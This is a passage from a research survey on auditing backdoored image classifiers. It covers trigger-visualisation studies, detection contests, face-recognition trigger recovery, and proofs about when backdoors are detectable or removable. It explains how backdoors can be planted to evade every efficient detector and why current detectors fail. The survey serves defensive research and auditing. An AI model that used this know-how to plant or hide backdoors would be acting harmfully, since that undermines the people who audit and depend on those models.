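Individual results differed widely from the averages. With RFLA-Gen, 100% of people identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork, while with RFLA-Perturb, 98% identified the fork. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools avoided some of these failures, but the overall score was only two points higher than with the best single tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

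TABOR scored 27% on style triggers, twice the rate expected from guessing, but this may be because people preferred certain answers when the pictures were unclear. For the jaguar style, TABOR and both Fourier tools scored between 28% and 35%, though none of the three helped much elsewhere. Casper and colleagues do not count any tool as successful on style triggers.

The inner-neuron results are a small test of intervening on activations. To choose which neurons to visualise, the researchers doubled each activation in the second-to-last layer on ordinary images and picked the ten neurons that raised the target class's logit most. People recognised 24% of triggers from CPPN visualisations of these neurons, compared with 37% from CPPN visualisations of the target class itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through many neurons together, and that the chosen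 neurons also produce distracting pictures.

The selection step may be another reason. If a neuron's activation is zero until the trigger appears, doubling it on a clean image still gives zero, so the method does not select that neuron. ABS avoids this by setting activations to chosen values instead of multiplying them. The result is therefore weak evidence against using internal neurons in general.

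The survey was also easier than an audit because the researchers told each tool the target class and, where it mattered, the source class, and the correct answer was always among the eight options. They tried replacing the people with CLIP, the model that compares images and text, but it did worse. For the three tools that helped people most, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was only 6% to 9%.

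SNAFUE also finds natural triggers. Casper and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet-18 to find patches that would make the model mistake one class for a similar one. Of the 5,000 best patches, 963 worked on at least half of the images tested. For example, a picture of a cat made the model classify envelopes as cartons.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new tool. They could also try to identify four more object triggers, which the organisers had kept secret, using any method. This second task was closer to a real audit because entrants had no list of options to choose from, although they knew the target classes.

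Researchers entered four new tools. An improved version of RFLA-Gen by Yun and colleagues set a new record on the original 12 triggers. The table shows how many of the secret triggers each entry identified. One entry used SNAFUE, an existing tool.

| Entry | How it works | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | Generates patches and compares the model's mistakes with a clean model's | 4 of 4 |
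| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Tests words as directions in activation space | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | Optimises a patch, describes it in words, then redraws it with an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Optimises pictures of the target class | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Finds real photographs that act like optimised patches | 1 of 4 |

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The potted plant triggered the label "punching bag", but the SNAFUE entry guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. The mistake is understandable because boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so a network may well use them as evidence for that class even without a backdoor.

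TextCAVs relies most directly on the model's activations. It trains a linear map that converts CLIP's vector for a word into a direction $v_c$ in the audited model's activation space. The model's sensitivity to the word is then

$$S_c = v_c^\top \nabla_a z_t,$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $z_t$ the logit of the target class. It estimates how much the logit would rise if the activations moved a little along that direction. To remove ordinary associations, the tool subtracts the same score for a clean model and lists the five words with the largest difference. Suppose "drumstick" scores 4.0 for "drum" in the audited model and 3.9 in the clean one, while "carrot" scores 3.1 and 0.4. "Drumstick" has the higher sensitivity, but "carrot" has the larger difference, 2.7 against 0.1, and goes to the top of the list.

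TextCAVs used internal directions to identify triggers without any triggered images, which the trigger-direction methods for vision transformers could not do. It works only for triggers that have a name and that CLIP recognises, so it could not have described the noise patches in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Both entries that identified all four secret triggers also relied on a clean model for comparison. An auditor may have one if the developer fine-tuned a public network, but would have to train one if the developer trained the model from scratch.

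Style triggers remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to interpret them, or that people may not recognise them from the tools' output.

### Newer tests on image models

A more recent contest made detection harder by removing most of what had helped the 2022 winners. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe their entry in the Rayan AI Contest, organised by Sharif University of Technology. Detectors received each model's weights and 1% of its clean training images, but no information about the attack, and had one minute per model. The attacks included clean-label poisoning and triggers that vary between images. The best team classified 79% of models correctly, Nafisi and colleagues 78%, and the tenth-placed team 65%.

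The method searches activations instead of pixels. It runs clean images through the first part of a ResNet, then adjusts the resulting activations for 100 steps to make the model as confident as possible in one class. It repeats this for every class and checks whether the highest score is an outlier. The method builds on Mm-Bd, which reached about 60%. Part of the improvement came from starting with real activations instead of random ones. In tests of every layer, an early one worked best.

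The outlier test fits an exponential distribution to the other classes' scores and flags the model if the probability of a score as high as the top one is below 8%. That threshold is better suited to the contest than to an audit. If a clean ten-class model's scores followed such a distribution, at least one would pass the threshold more than half the time. The rule can work only because clean models' scores are more even than that, which may not be true outside the contest. Like the winning classifiers of 2022, the method also doesn't show the auditor what the trigger looks like.

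Other recent contests have used different kinds of model. ACL's *Call for Participation* announced a 2026 challenge on removing backdoors from language models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a European Space Agency contest in which teams reconstructed triggers planted in models that forecast time series. The organisers included one case with no trigger to test for false positives. For a trigger shaped like a short wave, none of the top three teams centred it correctly in its time window, which lowered their accuracy, much as a shifted square lowers the IoU.

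Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, measured localisation on images again. They backdoored 50 face-recognition networks, each with one accessory as the trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method reconstructs a rough pattern by trigger inversion. It then compares the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories, finds the position and size at which each fits best, and pastes each onto clean faces to measure how often it activates the backdoor.

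The recovered accessory had an average IoU of 0.50 with the real one, compared with 0.38 for trying every accessory at many positions and sizes. The 0.50 average is well above the 28% from 2022, but the tasks differ. A hat goes on the head and sunglasses over the eyes, so the method had far fewer plausible positions to choose from, and the list contained accessories similar to the attacker's.

In 92% of the networks, the method found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of faces. Its top five included an accessory of the right type and colour in only 74% of the networks, so some of the accessories that worked differed from the real trigger. The method also found working accessories in networks with no backdoor. In a separate test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, its AUROC was 0.82, and at a threshold of 80% it flagged half of the clean networks. Raj and colleagues consider these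 detections unintended backdoors but count them as false alarms.

When the backdoor required two accessories at once, the average IoU rose to 0.89, but the method's top five included the right accessories in only 20% of cases. The wrong accessories still activated the backdoor on 89% of faces on average. An auditor could know almost exactly where the trigger goes and have a pair of accessories that activates the backdoor, without knowing which ones the attacker used.

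## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

A contest tests detectors only on the backdoors that its organisers and entrants planted, so a detector with a perfect score might still miss another attack. A proof can cover every attack of some kind, or every possible detector, but only under assumptions that may not fit real image models.

### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so every label is still correct. A cat in a hat is also a plausible picture. A model trained on this data is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears in a picture of something else.

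A second collection could contain exactly the same pictures because the owners really did photograph their cats in hats. The first collection contains a planted backdoor, while the second contains only a natural trigger. A detector must return the same result for identical files, so it is wrong about one of the collections. Access to the model's activations doesn't help, because training on the same data produces the same model.

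Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Filters such as spectral signatures assume that poisoned activations separate from clean ones, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. ISPL, another filter for training data, assumes that poisoned pictures don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can try to violate that assumption.

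Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which models favour the given label on pictures with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training pictures have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If the average margin for pictures with a red square is 2.00 after training on 250 of them and 2.02 after training on 251, the strength is 0.02. Adding another picture containing sky would change the model much less. The argument for the assumption is that a stronger feature that was equally common would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would then have no reason to single out the attacker's.

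To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks per attack, each on a random part of CIFAR-10 (usually half), and estimated how each training picture affects the output on every other picture. They proved that if these estimates are accurate and the assumption holds by a wide enough margin, the poisoned pictures are the strongest group of their size. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search, removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of pictures, and retrained.

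Accuracy on triggered pictures was then 83% to 85% in all eight settings, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. ISPL did slightly better in six settings but reached only 71% in another.

In one setting, with 5% of the data poisoned and mislabelled, the assumption failed at first. Half of the training set already contained so many triggered pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. A very effective trigger can therefore look weak if the defender measures it using subsets that are too large. The method also can't show that anyone planted a trigger, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too.

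### How far a backdoored task lies from the clean one

The hat is hard to detect because a model that associates hats with cats behaves much like an ordinary one. Reese and colleagues report that the Indiana University team in TrojAI quantified this similarity. The team treats the clean task and the backdoored task as two probability distributions over pairs of images and labels. The backdoor distance $d$ is the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Someone who sees a single pair, equally likely to come from either distribution, can correctly guess its source with probability at most $(1+d)/2$.

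Let $p$ be the share of ordinary images on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor. When the backdoored task contains triggered images at least as often as ordinary data does, the team's theorem gives

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)p \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,p, \qquad Z = 1-\frac{p}{\kappa}+\beta p.$$

Here $\kappa$ is how many times more likely those images are to appear in ordinary data without the trigger than with it. $\beta$ sets how much weight the backdoored task gives to triggered images, and $\Delta$ is how much the labels of triggered images differ between the two tasks, from 0 to 1. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

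Suppose a trigger works on 90% of images, almost never occurs naturally ($\kappa = 1000$) and always changes the label ($\Delta = 1$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the distance is 0.083. If the trigger works on only one class, so that $p$ is 9%, the distance falls to 0.009. This is consistent with the trouble activation clustering has with class-specific triggers.

A trigger that works on every class can have the same small distance if it resembles the hat. Suppose 9% of ordinary images already contain the trigger, and 90% of these already have the target label. The backdoor then changes the label on only the other 10% of these images, so the distance is again 0.009.

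In practice, the distance also increases if the trigger still works when slightly altered, because more inputs then activate the backdoor. Side effects, meaning images without the trigger on which the backdoored model disagrees with a clean one, increase it too. WaNet's extra training teaches the model to ignore warps similar to the trigger, which should reduce the distance because fewer inputs activate the backdoor.

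The theorem doesn't prove the Indiana team's view that the distance determines how detectable a backdoor is. The theorem compares what two models do, but an auditor can also read their weights, which may be very different even when the models behave almost identically. A large distance doesn't guarantee detection either, because an auditor without triggered images can't sample the part of the distribution where the tasks differ.

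### Deciding whether one input triggers a backdoor

The problem changes if the auditor already has a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a class that both players know.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
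3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger and may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on more random inputs. The trigger here is one complete input, not a pattern the attacker can add to any picture.

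The attacker must choose the original function before learning the trigger. Otherwise, if the functions each answer 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an original that answers 1 only on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated input to judge, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

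In their main theorem, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability close to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/V$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every combination of outputs. For example, rules that output 1 above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can assign either output to any single number but can't output 1 for 3 and 0 for 5.

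The defender wins by relearning the function from samples of its answers. Each sample covers about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that at least four in five samples contain no altered answer. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, then takes a majority vote over many samples. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. The chance of failure is at most about $15V\varepsilon$, or 0.15% for $V = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$.

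A large neural network can have a VC dimension $V$ in the millions, and with the same $\varepsilon$ the guarantee no longer holds. The attacker can then choose a task with $V$ equally likely inputs on which every combination of answers is possible. Changing one answer affects only $1/V$ of the inputs, and the other answers don't reveal the change. Photographs are much more regular than the inputs in such a task, so a defender could do better on them than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem doesn't cover attackers who choose the trigger, as real ones do.

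Computing time is another obstacle because the relearning step can take exponentially long. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the circuit's full description and the suspicious input.

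### What a function's inner workings can reveal

For some classes of functions, examining how a function computes its answer is much faster than relearning the function. A decision tree tests bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf after 20 tests receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs get that deep.

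A backdoor that changes very few answers must place its trigger at a deep leaf of the decision tree. If the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. If the backdoor may change at most a fraction $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ of answers, $a + b$ must be at least 40. Because the trigger is chosen at random, $a is almost always below 20, so $b$ is almost always above 20. The defender only has to run the tree once on an input and check whether the depth is above 20.

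This is the closest the theory comes to inspecting activations, but Christiano and colleagues also give an example where a similar check fails. A formula outputs 1 if its last two input bits are 1, and a backdoored version also outputs 1 if every bit before the last is 1. With 21 bits, the straightforward way of writing the backdoored version includes a part that switches on for only one in a million random inputs, which would stand out. Thomas Read, whom they credit with the example, found an equivalent formula in which every gate (the counterpart of a neuron) receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looks for gates with unusual inputs finds nothing.

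The example is a warning about checking neurons one at a time for rare activations. It doesn't rule out ablation or patching, which test what a component does to the output. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it, and searching a vision transformer for directions instead of single neurons is a similar idea.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

An auditor of a finished model usually has no suspicious input to start from, and two results limit what the auditor can detect without one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that any kind of model can contain a backdoor that no efficient detector can find by querying the model. Under the same assumptions, certain simple networks can contain backdoors that no efficient detector can find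 even by reading all the weights and training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for pretrained image classifiers, assuming that the statistical problem of sparse PCA detection is hard. It shows that there are some backdoored models that no efficient detector can reliably tell from clean reference models, even with access to every parameter.

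These results also apply to methods that examine a model's internals. Ablating neurons, patching activations between clean images and searching for a trigger direction are all efficient computations on the weights, so if no efficient detector works on a model, none of these methods will either. Locating the trigger is no easier than detecting the backdoor, because a method that efficiently recovered planted triggers, and found nothing as effective in clean models, would also be a detector.

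The 2026 guarantee concerns ever wider networks, so it doesn't establish how well a detector can do at a given size. It also compares backdoored models with clean ones built for the proof, not with a typical developer's models. An auditor who has the original pretrained model could still notice that someone changed the weights. The proof doesn't cover auditors who already have a triggered image, or defences that act during training.

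Choudhary and colleagues tested three trigger-inversion methods on 90 backdoored models and 90 clean reference models, covering three architectures and three datasets. Adding up their results gives these counts:

| | Backdoored models flagged | Clean reference models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

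Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance. UNICORN did somewhat better but still missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models. Checking clean accuracy is much simpler and might have beaten all three. In the convolutional networks, the attack lowered average clean accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, while the clean reference models lost at most 0.2. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have flagged many of these backdoored models from the drop alone. In the vision transformers, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

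Both results are compatible with the high contest scores. The proofs show that an attacker who controls the model can hide a backdoor from every efficient detector, but they don't show that ordinary attacks do so. NIST planted its image triggers by poisoning the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably leaves detectable traces, given how well spectral methods work. Some contest networks evaded particular detectors, but they weren't proved undetectable, and new detectors caught them. An auditor can therefore reasonably expect to find many poisoned models, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled attacker who controlled training.

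### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the defender picks a random number, such as 20, and uses the program to compute 37 + 20, 45 − 20 and the sum of the two answers. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. The defender repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong, because the defender never relies on its answer to that sum.

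The same approach works for a model that should compute a linear function. Suppose the true rule is $2x+1$ and an attacker has corrupted the answer at $x = 10$. The defender queries the model at 3 and 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line to $x = 10$, which gives 21. With many input variables, the defender picks pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extends each line to that input, and takes the median of the answers. This needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables. However, the basic method magnifies small errors in the model in proportion to the number of variables.

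The attacker can make the model as malicious as they like, provided it is accurate on average, which the defender can check. The security assumption is that the task's correct labels are close to a function with a known simple structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The attacker may choose the input here, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the task and the input is drawn at random.

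Photographs don't meet these conditions. The proofs require inputs spread evenly over a region or over all strings of bits, and nobody knows a simple formula for deciding whether a picture shows a cat. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for tasks without structure, querying the suspect model saves almost nothing compared with training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

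Simpler repairs offer less certainty. Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an image can neutralise small triggers, but an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all images close to the original. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should shift from detection to removal, but they had mixed results when they retrained models' final layers on a set of clean images about 1% of the size of the training set. After 20 passes, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 80% to 3% in a ResNet-18 on house-number images, but was still above 99% in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.
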